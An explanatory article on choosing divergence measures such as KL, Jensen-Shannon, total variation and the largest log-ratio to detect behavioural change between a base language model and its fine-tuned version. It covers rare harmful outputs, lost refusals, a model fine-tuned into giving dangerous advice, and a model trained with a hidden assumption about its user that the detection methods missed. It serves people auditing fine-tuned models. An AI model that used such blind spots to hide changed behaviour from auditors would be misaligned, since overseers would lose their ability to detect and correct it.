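# Choosing divergence measures to find behavioural change between a base model and its fine-tuned version

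## Comparing two versions of a language model: the basic terms

Fine-tuning is the further training of a language model that already works. Developers use it to give a model a house style, to make it better at medicine or mathematics, or to teach it which requests to refuse, and it often changes other things too. To find out what a round of fine-tuning did, researchers compare the base model, which is the model before that training, with the fine-tuned model, which is the model after it. "Base" is a relative term, since the starting model may itself be a finished chatbot. A checkpoint is any saved version of a model.

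A base model and its fine-tuned version both assign probabilities to possible continuations of a text. A natural way to compare them is to measure how far those probabilities have moved, using statistical formulas called divergence measures. Which of two changes counts as larger can depend on the measure. Choosing a measure requires some understanding of what a language model computes, how fine-tuning changes the result, and how much of that result an outsider can see.

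### From a prefix to a response

A language model handles text in tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single characters. Its vocabulary is the full set of tokens it can produce, typically tens of thousands of them or more. Given a prefix, meaning the prompt and all the text so far, the model computes a raw score for every token in the vocabulary. This score is the token's logit. A function called the softmax then turns the logits into probabilities, and the software draws the next token at random according to those probabilities, as Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues explain in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025). If zᵢ is the logit of token i, its probability is

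P(i) = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The complete list of these probabilities is the next-token distribution for that prefix.

If the vocabulary held only three tokens, "Paris", "Lyon" and "a", with logits of 5, 2 and 1 after the prefix "The capital of France is", the softmax would give them probabilities of 93.6%, 4.7% and 1.7%. Adding 10 to all three logits would not change these probabilities, because they depend only on the differences between logits. The softmax also never returns zero, so every token has some chance of being chosen, even an inappropriate one. Many of these probabilities are tiny, which is one reason people usually work with their logarithms, called log-probabilities. In the example, these are about −0.07 for "Paris" and −4.07 for "a".

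Temperature is a number that divides every logit before the softmax. Values below 1 sharpen the distribution and values above 1 flatten it. Truncation removes unlikely tokens before sampling, keeping either the k most likely tokens (top-k) or the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p (top-p). Both settings can change how different two models look.

Once the software has drawn a token, that token joins the prefix and the computation starts again. The probability of a whole response is therefore a product, which Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives as the standard description of how these models work. For a prompt x and a response of n tokens, y₁ to yₙ:

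P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

On a logarithmic scale the product becomes a sum, and the log-probability of a response is the total of the log-probabilities of its tokens.

The probability of a response is the product of its token probabilities, so small differences compound. A response of 100 tokens, each with a probability of 0.90, has an overall probability of about 0.00003. If each token's probability rises to 0.91, the whole response becomes three times as likely, although the shift at any single position is hard to notice. Two models can also agree almost perfectly at every token except one. If that token is the first word of the reply and determines whether the model refuses or answers, the two models will produce quite different text.

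### What fine-tuning changes

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate example responses to prompts. At each position in a demonstrated response, it raises the probability of the token that comes next, given the prefix up to that point. It does this by minimising the negative log-probability of the demonstrated tokens, summed over the response. *A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design* (2026) restates this as pulling the next-token distribution towards a target that puts probability 1 on the demonstrated token and 0 on everything else. Since the probabilities at any prefix must sum to one, raising the demonstrated token's probability lowers the total probability of the other tokens.

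In reinforcement learning, the model is trained on its own output. It generates responses, a reward function scores them, and the update makes high-scoring responses more likely. The reward may come from a second model trained on human preferences, or from an automatic check, such as whether the answer to a mathematics problem is right. *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, treats the source of the training text as the main distinction between the two methods. Lambert adds that supervised fine-tuning updates a model token by token towards one particular text, whereas reinforcement learning from human feedback works on complete responses and also signals which kinds of response to avoid. The two methods also tend to change the model differently. On competition mathematics, *Sparse but Critical* (2026) found that supervised fine-tuning reshuffled the ranking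 of tokens more broadly, while reinforcement learning altered fewer positions and mostly chose among tokens the base model already ranked highly.

Many of the changes fine-tuning makes are to a model's style. Lambert gave Llama 3.1 405B Base, which has no fine-tuning, and Tülu 3 405B, which is fine-tuned, the same unfinished sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. Both named George W. Bush. The base model then continued with senators, executive orders and stray facts about the calendar, like text scraped from a web page, while the fine-tuned model wrote two tidy sentences and stopped.

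*Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) compared two releases of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on everyday prompts. The share of responses containing a table rose from 0.7% to 13.9%, and the share containing typeset equations rose from 5.2% to 11.1%. These changes are harmless, though not every user will like them.

The same researchers also examined a version of the chat model Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct fine-tuned on risky financial advice. In 3.4% of paired responses to held-out everyday prompts, the fine-tuned model gave unethical or dangerous advice and the base model did not. The reverse never happened. The same fine-tuning also shortened the average response from 495.8 tokens to 68.1, so it produced a rare but dangerous change alongside a large stylistic one that anyone would notice.

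Suppose a base model refuses a request for help with a weapon 99.9% of the time and its fine-tuned version refuses 99% of the time. The probability of refusal falls by only 0.9 percentage points, but the probability of any other response rises tenfold, from 0.1% to 1%. A measure based on differences will therefore rank this change very differently from one based on ratios.

### Whether, how much, and where

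People who ask for "the difference" between two models may want to know whether behaviour has changed, how much it has changed, or where it has changed. A method that works very well for one of these questions can be nearly useless for another.

Chauvin and colleagues built a very cheap test of whether anything has changed between two versions of a model. They send each version the single letter "x" several times, record the log-probabilities for the first token of each reply, and check whether the averages differ by more than chance would explain. In experiments on models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, the test could detect a single step of fine-tuning on a single example. They also ran it every hour for over four months on 189 commercial endpoints (an endpoint is one provider's connection to one model) and flagged 37 suspected changes. What those changes were is unknown. Two of the providers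 they contacted declined to give details and two did not reply. The test can't identify the cause, because a new graphics card or a revised system prompt can set it off just as fine-tuning can. Chauvin and colleagues accept this and propose the test as an alarm that prompts a closer look.

*Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* (Ciaperoni, Pappalardo and colleagues, 2026) defines a behaviour as any measurable property of a model, such as its refusal rate, and a behavioural shift as a change in that measurement beyond a threshold. The threshold depends on the measurement and on what is at stake. In the paper's invented example, a medical assistant tells users with urgent symptoms to call for help 85% of the time before fine-tuning and 90% afterwards. With a threshold of 10 percentage points, this is not a shift. The developer then adds an instruction to reason step by step,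 and the figure falls to 20%, which is a shift, but one caused by the prompt and not the fine-tuning. Both models should therefore be given the same prompts, including system instructions, so that the effect of fine-tuning is not confused with the effect of a different prompt.

A divergence measure also produces a number, but it measures how much the probabilities differ without identifying any behaviour. A large shift in probability is not necessarily important. For example, if a model starts opening every reply with "Certainly" instead of "Sure", its probabilities shift a lot without any interesting change in behaviour.

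The location of a change can mean the prompts that bring it out, the positions in the response it affects, the tokens that become more or less likely, or the behaviours that differ. Safety auditors usually want to know this, and averages reveal it poorly. If fine-tuning transforms a model's answers to one prompt in a thousand and leaves the rest unchanged, averaging over all the prompts shrinks the difference a thousandfold. A slight change of tone across every answer can easily produce a larger average. Ciaperoni and colleagues allow for this by letting the behavioural measurement apply either to a whole model or to a single input.

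### Two ways for an output to be rare

Suppose that one in 10,000 responses from a fine-tuned model is harmful. Every prompt might carry a 1 in 10,000 chance of a harmful response, or one prompt in 10,000 might always produce one while the rest never do. The overall rate is the same in both cases, but an auditor would have to look for the harmful responses in different ways.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, describe two axes of safety evaluation, the distribution of inputs and the distribution of outputs for one input, and argue that most existing work has looked only at the inputs. They took 313 harmful requests, worded plainly with no tricks to get round the model's training. When Llama-3.1-8B always produced its most likely token, it answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. When they sampled 10,000 responses to each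 request at a temperature of 1, 74.0% of the requests got at least one harmful answer. The figures for Olmo-3-7B were 0.3% and 17.9%. Testers who sample each prompt once will mostly miss these unlikely outputs, but users collectively will encounter them. At a million queries a day, a harmful output with a probability of one in a million occurs about once a day on average.

The opposite case is an output that is likely, or even certain, on an unusual prompt. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, isolate this case by having the model always pick its top token. The input then determines the output, so an event can be rare only because few inputs lead to it. The events they study occur on between one input in 100,000 and one in a billion. These rates hold only for the assumed mix of inputs. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs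 in Language Models* (2024) notes that rare inputs can become much more common when circumstances change, above all when someone searches for them.

If fine-tuning raises the probability of a harmful reply to an ordinary prompt from one in a million to one in a thousand, the increase is already present in the next-token distributions along the reply. Someone who can read those distributions in full may find it without ever sampling the reply. If the harmful reply depends on an unusual prompt, precise measurements on ordinary prompts will not locate it. They may still reveal that the models differ, because fine-tuning typically changes all of a model's weights and so slightly changes its predictions on unrelated text. These changes make the one-letter test possible.

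Some behaviours are rare in both ways. Kempf and colleagues tested two methods on a version of Google's Gemma 2 9B that had been trained to assume, without being told, that its user was a woman. Neither method detected this behaviour. Few of their everyday prompts could reveal the assumption, and even on those it appeared seldom and inconsistently.

### How much of each model an outsider can see

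Researchers studying open-weight models, and developers examining their own, normally have the weights of both versions. They can feed the same text to each model and read all the logits at every position. The logits give the full next-token distributions, including the probabilities of very unlikely tokens. The researcher still has to choose the text, which might come from the base model, the fine-tuned model or a third source, and the result can depend on that choice.

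Commercial interfaces show less. Some return log-probabilities, but only for the few most likely tokens at each position. Of 710 endpoints that Chauvin and colleagues could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, 164 (23%) returned any log-probabilities, for 5 to 20 tokens at each position. For a token missing from the list, we know only that its probability is no higher than the lowest one listed. If the twentieth token has a probability of 0.1%, another token could rise from 0.0001% to 0.05% without appearing on the list.

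Even this much is not always available. According to O'Reilly's *Don't Blame the Model*, written after the release of the Claude 4.6 models, Google supplied at most the top 20 log-probabilities, OpenAI supplied none for its GPT-5 models and Anthropic had never supplied any. Two developers reported exceptions. One wrote in *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a post on OpenAI's forum, that those two models did return log-probabilities with reasoning switched off. Another complained in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models* that Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash returned none, though the older 2.5 Flash did. According to O'Reilly, providers have a commercial reason to withhold log-probabilities, because they make it easier for a competitor to train a copy of the model on its outputs.

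Text is the only output that every provider has to supply. Kempf and colleagues compared text alone, collecting responses from both models to 1,000 shared prompts and searching them for systematic differences. Text is what users actually receive, and it allows comparisons between models from different companies whose vocabularies don't match. However, finding unlikely responses takes many samples. If a prompt produces a certain response once in 10,000 times, a tester must sample that prompt about 30,000 times to have a 95% chance of seeing the response at least once.

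## What each measure can and cannot see, by the mathematics

Suppose a researcher has the full next-token distributions of a base model and its fine-tuned version after the same prefix. To reduce them to a single number, a divergence measure must weight some tokens more than others, and these weights determine which changes look large.

### The formulas

Let B(i) be the probability that the base model gives to token i, and F(i) the probability that the fine-tuned model gives to it. KL divergence, short for Kullback-Leibler divergence, averages the logarithm of the ratio between them. It comes in two directions, because the average can follow either model:

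KL(fine-tuned‖base) = Σᵢ F(i) ln( F(i) / B(i) )

KL(base‖fine-tuned) = Σᵢ B(i) ln( B(i) / F(i) )

KL(fine-tuned‖base) is an average over tokens sampled from the fine-tuned model. Each token contributes the logarithm of how many times likelier it is under the fine-tuned model than under the base model. KL(base‖fine-tuned) is the same calculation with the two models swapped. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

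KL is never negative, even though some terms in these sums are. The logarithm is concave, so the average of ln(B/F) cannot exceed the logarithm of the average of B/F. When the fine-tuned model chooses the tokens, the average of B/F is at most 1, so the average of ln(B/F) is at most zero. KL(fine-tuned‖base) is the negative of that average, so it is zero when the two lists are identical and positive otherwise. It has no upper limit, and is infinite if the base model gives a probability of exactly zero to a token that the fine-tuned model can produce.

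Jensen-Shannon divergence (JS) compares each model with an equal mixture of the two, M(i) = ½F(i) + ½B(i):

JS = ½ KL(fine-tuned‖M) + ½ KL(base‖M)

Neither model's probability for a token can be more than twice the mixture's, so JS cannot exceed ln 2, or about 0.693. *Sparse but Critical* preferred JS to KL because it is symmetric, stays finite when one model rules out a token that the other allows, and has an upper limit that stops a few extreme values from dominating an average. That limit is useful for describing typical tokens, but it can be a drawback when looking for rare harmful behaviour, because the extreme values may be the ones that matter.

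Total variation (TV) uses differences instead of ratios:

TV = ½ Σᵢ |F(i) − B(i)|

This is also the largest difference between the two models in the probability of any event, where an event is any set of tokens. The set with the largest difference contains every token that fine-tuning made more likely. *Total Variation Distance Estimation in Autoregressive Models* (Price, Tian and colleagues, 2026) gives two more interpretations. If TV is 0.01, you can pair draws from the two models so that they agree 99% of the time. And if someone flips a coin to choose a model, shows you one token from it and asks which model it was, you will be wrong at least (1 − TV)/2 of the time, which here is 49.5%.

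TV is also used in speculative decoding, where a small, fast model drafts tokens and a large model accepts or rejects them. *VIA-SD* (Xian, He and colleagues, 2026) notes that when this procedure reproduces the large model's distribution exactly, the share of drafted tokens it rejects equals the TV between the two models. If a base model drafted tokens for its fine-tuned version, the rejection rate would therefore be the TV between them.

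Top-k overlap is the crudest of these measures. If Tₖ stands for a model's k likeliest tokens, then

top-k overlap = (number of tokens in both Tₖ(fine-tuned) and Tₖ(base)) / k

It ignores the order of tokens within the top k, the sizes of their probabilities, and everything that happens further down the list.

None of these formulas uses the meaning of a token. Moving probability from "Sure" to "Certainly" counts the same as moving it from "Sure" to "No". Wasserstein distance can treat the first move as smaller, but only if someone supplies a distance between the outcomes.

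### Three changes at a single position

The measures are easiest to compare on small examples. In the first, the model chooses between two synonyms, and fine-tuning changes their probabilities from 0.6 and 0.4 to 0.4 and 0.6. In the second, the probability of a token that begins a harmful answer rises from one in a billion to one in 10,000. In the third, the probability of a token that begins a refusal falls from 1% to one in a million. In the second and third examples, the other tokens keep their relative probabilities, and the token in question is never among the two most likely.

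| Measure | Synonyms swapped (0.6/0.4 → 0.4/0.6) | Harmful token gained (10⁻⁹ → 10⁻⁴) | Refusal token lost (10⁻² → 10⁻⁶) |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL(fine-tuned‖base), nats | 0.081 | 0.00105 | 0.010 |
| KL(base‖fine-tuned), nats | 0.081 | 0.00010 | 0.082 |
| JS, nats | 0.020 | 0.000035 | 0.0035 |
| TV | 0.20 | 0.00010 | 0.010 |
| Top-1 overlap | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Top-2 overlap | 100% | 100% | 100% |

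When the harmful token's probability rises from one in a billion to 0.0001, KL(fine-tuned‖base) is about ten times KL(base‖fine-tuned). In KL(fine-tuned‖base), the token's term is its new probability times the logarithm of its growth, or 0.0001 × ln(100,000) = 0.00115. The other tokens' probabilities shrink slightly, which subtracts 0.00010 and leaves a total of 0.00105. In KL(base‖fine-tuned), the harmful token's term is weighted by its old probability and is negligible, so almost all of the total of 0.00010 comes from the slight shrinkage of the other tokens.

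There is a general pattern here. When a token rises from a tiny probability b to a much larger but still small probability f, and the other tokens make room in proportion, the measures come out approximately as follows:

- KL(fine-tuned‖base) ≈ f × (ln(f/b) − 1)
- KL(base‖fine-tuned) ≈ f
- TV ≈ f
- JS ≈ 0.35 × f

Only the first expression contains the starting probability. If the harmful token had started a million times rarer, at 10⁻¹⁵, KL(fine-tuned‖base) would have been 0.0024 instead of 0.00105, and the other measures would hardly have changed. For a token that disappears, KL(base‖fine-tuned) is the measure that depends on how far the probability fell. KL(fine-tuned‖base) is therefore more sensitive to behaviour that a model has gained, and KL(base‖fine-tuned) to behaviour that it has lost. A developer worried about both new harmful answers and vanishing refusals needs to compute KL in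 both directions.

Even the better direction of KL does not rank the changes by importance. Swapping the synonyms scores 77 times higher than gaining the harmful token by KL(fine-tuned‖base), about 580 times higher by JS, and 2,000 times higher by TV. The lost refusal scores about the same as the synonym swap by KL(base‖fine-tuned), at 0.082 against 0.081, but a model makes many choices between synonyms in a single response, and two such swaps would outweigh the refusal. All of these measures except top-k overlap are sums weighted in some way by probability, so a harmless change to common tokens can always outweigh a harmful change to a rare one.

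The measures can still rank changes differently. Suppose the probability of one of two everyday words rises from 50% to 51%. TV is 0.01, which is 100 times its value for the harmful token, but KL(fine-tuned‖base) is only 0.0002, a fifth of its value for the harmful token. For small shifts between common tokens, KL grows with the square of the shift, while TV grows in proportion to it. Of the measures in the table, only KL(fine-tuned‖base) ranks the harmful token above this trivial shift. KL(base‖fine-tuned) and JS both rank the shift higher, and top-k overlap could at most detect a change of rank between the two common words.

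### From tokens to whole responses, and whose text to score

A researcher would often like to know the divergence between two distributions over whole responses. Nobody can list all the possible responses, but KL has a property that makes this unnecessary. Because the probability of a response is a product of token probabilities, the log-ratio for a response y to a prompt x is a sum over its tokens:

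ln( F(y | x) / B(y | x) ) = Σₜ ln( F(yₜ | x, earlier tokens) / B(yₜ | x, earlier tokens) )

The response-level KL(fine-tuned‖base) is the average of the left-hand side over responses that the fine-tuned model writes. To average the right-hand side, take one position at a time. Hold the prefix fixed and average over the next token, which the fine-tuned model chooses. The result is the KL(fine-tuned‖base) between the two next-token distributions at that prefix. Then average over prefixes, which the fine-tuned model also wrote. Adding up the positions gives

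response-level KL(fine-tuned‖base) = Σₜ (average, over prefixes written by the fine-tuned model, of the next-token KL(fine-tuned‖base) at position t)

This is the chain rule for KL. It also holds for responses of different lengths, provided each response includes its end token. Price and colleagues think the rule is largely why KL became the default measure in practice, since researchers can estimate a response-level quantity without bias just by comparing logits step by step.

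The proof requires the prefixes to be sampled from the model named first in the KL, because the KL is an average over that model's outputs. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024), a paper on the limits of KL penalties in reinforcement learning, likewise defines the divergence of a new model from the old one as an average over the situations that the new model reaches.

Suppose that, for a certain prompt, both models open with either "Sure" or a refusal. The base model opens with "Sure" 0.1% of the time, and the fine-tuned model does so 50% of the time. After a refusal, the two models continue identically. After "Sure", the rest of the reply differs by 2 nats. The first word contributes 2.76 nats to KL(fine-tuned‖base). In text written by the fine-tuned model, half the replies begin with "Sure", so the rest of the reply adds 1 nat, for a total of 3.76. In text written by the base model, only one reply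 in 1,000 begins with "Sure", so the rest of the reply adds only 0.002 nats. A researcher who scored only the base model's text would almost entirely miss that the two models differ in how they comply.

If only base-written text is available, the correct response-level quantity to compute from it is KL(base‖fine-tuned). Text from a third source, such as a collection of web pages, gives neither KL(base‖fine-tuned) nor KL(fine-tuned‖base). The average divergence on such text can still be useful for comparing several fine-tuned models on equal terms, but it describes how they predict that text, not how their own responses differ.

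In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) correctly match the direction of KL to the model that wrote the text. They used reinforcement learning to make the chat model Gemma-3-12B-IT state fewer falsehoods, then tested whether training had changed the model mainly where it used to go wrong. They computed KL(base‖fine-tuned) at each token of the base model's completions and KL(fine-tuned‖base) at each token of the fine-tuned model's completions. A grader model with web search had already marked the factual claims in the text as supported or unsupported.

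| Text scored | Direction | Supported claims, nats per token | Unsupported claims, nats per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model's completions | KL(base‖fine-tuned) | 0.0127 | 0.0166 |
| Fine-tuned model's completions | KL(fine-tuned‖base) | 0.0151 | 0.0187 |

The divergence is higher on unsupported claims in both rows, by 31% and 24%, although the paper's main text describes the gap as 10–20%. This is consistent with training having changed the model most where it was making things up, but it is only modest evidence. The standard deviations across completions range from 0.007 to 0.012, about half the size of the means or more, so the values for the two kinds of claim overlap heavily. The rows are harder to compare than the columns because they differ in both the direction of the KL and the text, and either or both could explain the higher numbers in the second row.

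The chain rule can also be used to limit the KL of a whole response by limiting it at each token. *Anchored Decoding* (He, Hayase and colleagues, 2026) aims to prevent a capable model from reciting copyrighted books by keeping its output close to that of a weaker "safe" model trained only on openly licensed text. At each token, the method blends the two models' distributions, staying as close to the capable model as it can while keeping the KL from the blend to the safe model within an allowance. Because the prefixes come from the blend, which is the first distribution in the KL, the allowances add up to a limit for the whole response. Any allowance unused at one token carries forward to later ones.

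TV and JS have no equivalent rule. Adding up the average token-level TVs gives only an upper limit on the response-level TV, and in a long response that limit soon passes 1, the largest value TV can take, so it is useless. Harmless changes can also use up most of the range of the true response-level TV. Suppose a response contains 100 independent choices between synonyms, each with the swap from the table above. The response-level TV is already about 0.96, so even a drastic further change can add at most 0.04. KL would be 8.1 nats and has no upper limit.

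Token-level JS does not sum to response-level JS, because the two use different mixtures of the models. The response-level mixture weights both models equally at the first token, then gives more weight to whichever model was likelier to have written the text so far, whereas token-level JS weights them equally at every position. *Sparse but Critical* scored both models on text written by the model trained with reinforcement learning, and used token-level JS to find where the base model would have to change to imitate it. This is a reasonable use, but it misses any line of reasoning that only the base model would have started.

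### How far a rare behaviour can rise

A response-level KL close to zero sounds reassuring, and it is possible to work out exactly how reassuring it should be. Choose any behaviour that a response either shows or does not show, such as containing working instructions for a weapon. Let b be its probability under the base model and f its probability under the fine-tuned model. Now treat writing a response as two steps: first decide whether the response will show the behaviour, then pick a particular response of that kind. By the chain rule, the total KL is the KL of the first step plus the average KL of the second. The second part can't be negative, so

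f ln(f/b) + (1 − f) ln((1 − f)/(1 − b)) ≤ KL(fine-tuned‖base)

This is a case of the data-processing inequality, by which applying the same function to the outputs of two models cannot increase the KL between them. Here the function labels each output by whether the behaviour occurred. The inequality holds for every behaviour, including those nobody has thought to test for. *Tight simulation of a distribution using conditional samples* (Adar, 2025) lists both this inequality and the chain rule among the standard facts.

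Issa, Esposito and Gastpar (2019), in *Strengthened Information-theoretic Bounds on the Generalization Error*, developed the bound for a different purpose, limiting the chance that a learning algorithm does far worse on new data than on its training data. They also proved that no tighter bound can be derived from b and the KL alone, because for any b and any KL up to ln(1/b), there are two distributions that reach it exactly.

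The bound is weak for rare behaviour. Suppose the base model shows a behaviour once in a million responses, and the response-level KL(fine-tuned‖base) is 0.01 nats. Solving the inequality for f shows that the fine-tuned model may show the behaviour as often as once in about 640 responses, an increase of more than 1,500-fold. To guarantee at most a tenfold increase, the response-level KL would have to be below 0.000014 nats.

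The next table gives the highest rate a one-in-a-million behaviour can reach at several values of the response-level KL. The last column uses the equivalent bound for the KL in the other direction, which Issa and colleagues also describe.

| Response-level KL, nats | Highest possible rate if this is KL(fine-tuned‖base) | Highest possible rate if this is KL(base‖fine-tuned) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1 in 4,400 | 1 in 1,000 |
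| 0.01 | 1 in 640 | 1 in 100 |
| 0.1 | 1 in 84 | 1 in 10 |
| 1 | 9.5% | 63% |
| 5 | 41% | 99% |

An average of 0.01 nats per token adds up to 5 nats over a 500-token response, and at that point the bound rules out very little. But the bound describes the worst case. Most fine-tuning spreads its KL over thousands of small changes in wording, and the behaviour in question may not have changed at all. The same KL value can result from a large change in that behaviour or from none.

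KL(base‖fine-tuned) is better than KL(fine-tuned‖base) at detecting lost behaviour. If the base model shows a useful caution in 1% of responses, that caution could have vanished completely with a KL(fine-tuned‖base) of 0.0101 nats, but the same value of KL(base‖fine-tuned) means the rate cannot have fallen below about 0.16%.

So far the prompt has been fixed. Averaging over prompts weakens the guarantee for any one of them. For example, a fine-tuned model might match the base model on all but one prompt in 10,000. On that prompt it always gives a harmful answer, where the base model did so once in a million attempts. KL(fine-tuned‖base) is ln(1,000,000), or 13.8 nats, on that prompt, but only 0.0014 nats averaged over all the prompts. A single pair of swapped synonyms in every response would give an average nearly 60 times as large.

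Developers who fine-tune by reinforcement learning often train the model to maximise its reward minus a multiple of KL(fine-tuned‖base), as a safeguard against straying too far from the base model. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) accepts that outcomes the base model makes very unlikely should stay very unlikely, but argues that the base model is often only an imitation of the source the developer trusts, such as careful human writers. If the base model is a Bayesian imitator, training can be relied on to make KL(trusted‖base) small, which means that the imitator rarely rules out things the trusted source would do, though it may still allow things that source would never do. KL does not obey the triangle inequality, so KL(fine-tuned‖base) can be small even when KL(fine-tuned‖trusted) is large.

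A better-known inequality, Pinsker's, connects KL with TV:

TV ≤ √(KL / 2)

Pinsker's inequality holds for either direction of KL. Because TV is the largest difference in the probability of any event, the inequality gives a second bound on how much a behaviour's probability can rise. This bound is loose for rare behaviours. At a KL of 0.01 nats, it allows a one-in-a-million behaviour to reach about 7%, while the exact bound allows only 0.16%. It is much tighter for common events. For the swapped synonyms, it limits TV to 0.201, and the true value is 0.2.

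The inequality forces TV to be small when KL is small, but it puts no upper limit on KL when TV is small. Price and colleagues give the simplest example. If the base model never produces a certain token, and the fine-tuned model produces it with probability ε, then TV is ε and KL(fine-tuned‖base) is infinite, however small ε is. The softmax alone never produces such zeros, but truncation often does. An infinite KL correctly indicates that the fine-tuned model can produce something the base model could not. However, it doesn't measure how often this happens, and it makes any average that includes it infinite.

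### The largest ratio

KL allows rare behaviour to grow so much because it averages the log-ratio. A small set of responses can have an enormous ratio as long as the fine-tuned model seldom writes them. The obvious remedy is to take the largest log-ratio instead of the average:

D∞(fine-tuned‖base) = ln( the maximum of F(y)/B(y) over all responses y )

The usual name for this quantity is the Rényi divergence of infinite order. It sits at one end of a family which, as *A Variational Formula for Infinity-Rényi Divergence with Applications to Information Leakage* (2022) sets out, has a formula for every order α between 1 and infinity:

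Dα(fine-tuned‖base) = 1/(α − 1) × ln( Σ F(y)^α B(y)^(1−α) )

As α approaches 1, the formula becomes ordinary KL. Higher values of α give more weight to large ratios, and when α is infinite only the largest ratio counts.

The maximum log-ratio does limit relative growth. If no single response has become more than r times likelier, no set of responses can have either, so

F(behaviour) ≤ exp(D∞) × B(behaviour)

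*A New Approach to Adaptive Data Analysis and Learning via Maximal Leakage* (2019) uses the same step to control the risk of error when analysts reuse a dataset. If D∞ is 0.01, a one-in-a-million behaviour can rise only to 1.01 in a million. At the same value, it can rise to about one in 10,000 under the order-2 divergence and one in 640 under KL.

Like KL, this measure depends on the order of the two models. D∞(fine-tuned‖base) limits how much more likely any output can have become, but places no useful limit on how much less likely one can have become. *Simulation of Random Variables under Rényi Divergence Measures of All Orders* (2018) uses a symmetric version, the largest absolute difference between the two models' log-probabilities. In the three single-position examples, this version gives 0.41 for the swapped synonyms, 11.5 for the harmful token and 9.2 for the lost refusal. It is the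 only measure so far that scores both dangerous changes clearly above the harmless one.

The maximum probability ratio is very hard to estimate for whole responses. Unlike an average, which settles as samples accumulate, it can depend on one response that never appears in the sample. Suppose a response's probability has risen from 10⁻¹² in the base model to 10⁻⁶ in the fine-tuned model. Its ratio is a million to one, yet 10,000 samples from the fine-tuned model have only a 1% chance of including it. The largest ratio in a sample is therefore a lower bound on the true maximum, and we can't tell from the sample how much higher the true maximum might be.

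At a single prefix, anyone with both models' full logits can compute the maximum exactly, but it is often uninformative. A nonsense token whose probability rises from 10⁻¹⁵ to 10⁻¹¹ has a log-ratio of 9.2, the same as the lost refusal, yet users will almost certainly never see it. In a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, many could change this way. An auditor could ignore tokens below some minimum probability, but would then have to decide how improbable a harmful token must be before it can be ignored.

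The largest ratio is easier to limit during decoding than to measure between two finished models. He et al. show that their decoding method's guarantee still holds when the maximum log-ratio replaces KL. The software controls the distribution at each step, so it can cap each token's log-ratio before sampling, and the caps add up along the response. A researcher comparing two finished models would instead need to check every prefix that either model might reach.

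## How sampling error, vocabulary size and serving noise distort the numbers

The calculations so far assumed that both models' probabilities were known. In practice, a researcher has a limited number of prompts, the servers may return slightly different probabilities on each run, and sometimes only the generated text is available. Any of these problems can make two identical models look different or hide a real change.

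With the full logits of both models, a researcher can compute KL, JS and TV exactly at a single prefix, because the sums that define them run over a finite vocabulary. Sampling error arises because nobody can do this for every prompt and every prefix, and the ones a researcher picks may not be typical.

### Estimating KL from sampled responses

The simplest way to estimate response-level KL(fine-tuned‖base) is to draw M responses from the fine-tuned model and average their log-ratios:

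estimate = (1/M) Σₘ ln( F(yₘ) / B(yₘ) )

This is the Monte Carlo estimator. It is unbiased, so its average over many repetitions equals the true KL. KL is never negative, but a single estimate can be, because the log-ratio is negative for any response that the base model is more likely to write than the fine-tuned model is. In the earlier example, where the probabilities of two synonyms went from 0.6 and 0.4 to 0.4 and 0.6, one token drawn from the fine-tuned model gives an estimate of +0.405 with probability 60% and −0.405 with probability 40%. The true KL is 0.081.

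Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, proposed two alternatives that never go negative. Write r for B(y)/F(y), where y is a draw from the fine-tuned model. The ordinary log-ratio and the two alternatives are then:

- k1 = −ln r
- k2 = ½ (ln r)²
- k3 = (r − 1) − ln r

k2 is biased, but only slightly when the two models are close. k3 is unbiased, because the added term r − 1 averages to zero as long as the fine-tuned model can produce everything the base model can. Schulman tested all three on pairs of bell curves. When the true KL was 0.005, the standard deviation of a single k1 value was 20 times the true KL, against 1.42 times for k2 and k3. When the true KL was 0.5, k2 came out 25% too high and k3 was still unbiased.

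k3 works better on normal distributions than on language models. The next table shows k1 and k3 for the three single-position changes from the previous section. For the harmful token and the refusal token, it gives the value when some other token is drawn, which is nearly always the case.

| Change | True KL(fine-tuned‖base) | k1 from a typical draw | k3 from a typical draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synonyms swapped | 0.081 | +0.405 or −0.405 | 0.072 or 0.095 |
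| Harmful token gained | 0.00105 | −0.0001 | 0.000000005 |
| Refusal token lost | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.00005 |

For the synonyms, k3 varies far less than k1. For the harmful token, both estimators miss the change unless the token is sampled, and 1,000 draws have a 90% chance of missing it. For the lost refusal, k1 is right on almost every draw, while k3 is 200 times too low. The rest of k3's average comes from the one draw in a million that produces the refusal token, where k3 is nearly 10,000. So although k3 is unbiased, its estimate will be far too low unless the sample includes that token, and 1,000 draws almost certainly won't.

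Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, found the same weakness in a real model. Their base model was a version of GPT-2 trained on film reviews, and they fine-tuned it to write positive ones. They drew 4,000 responses to each of 512 prompts. The ordinary Monte Carlo estimator gave a KL of 6.76 nats, with a standard deviation of 0.16 when it used one response per prompt. k3 gave 6.28, with a standard deviation of 2.54. The problem came from negative reviews, which the base model wrote often and the fine-tuned model hardly ever, so r was very large when one appeared. Amini and colleagues attribute k3's bias to numerical instability in computing r.

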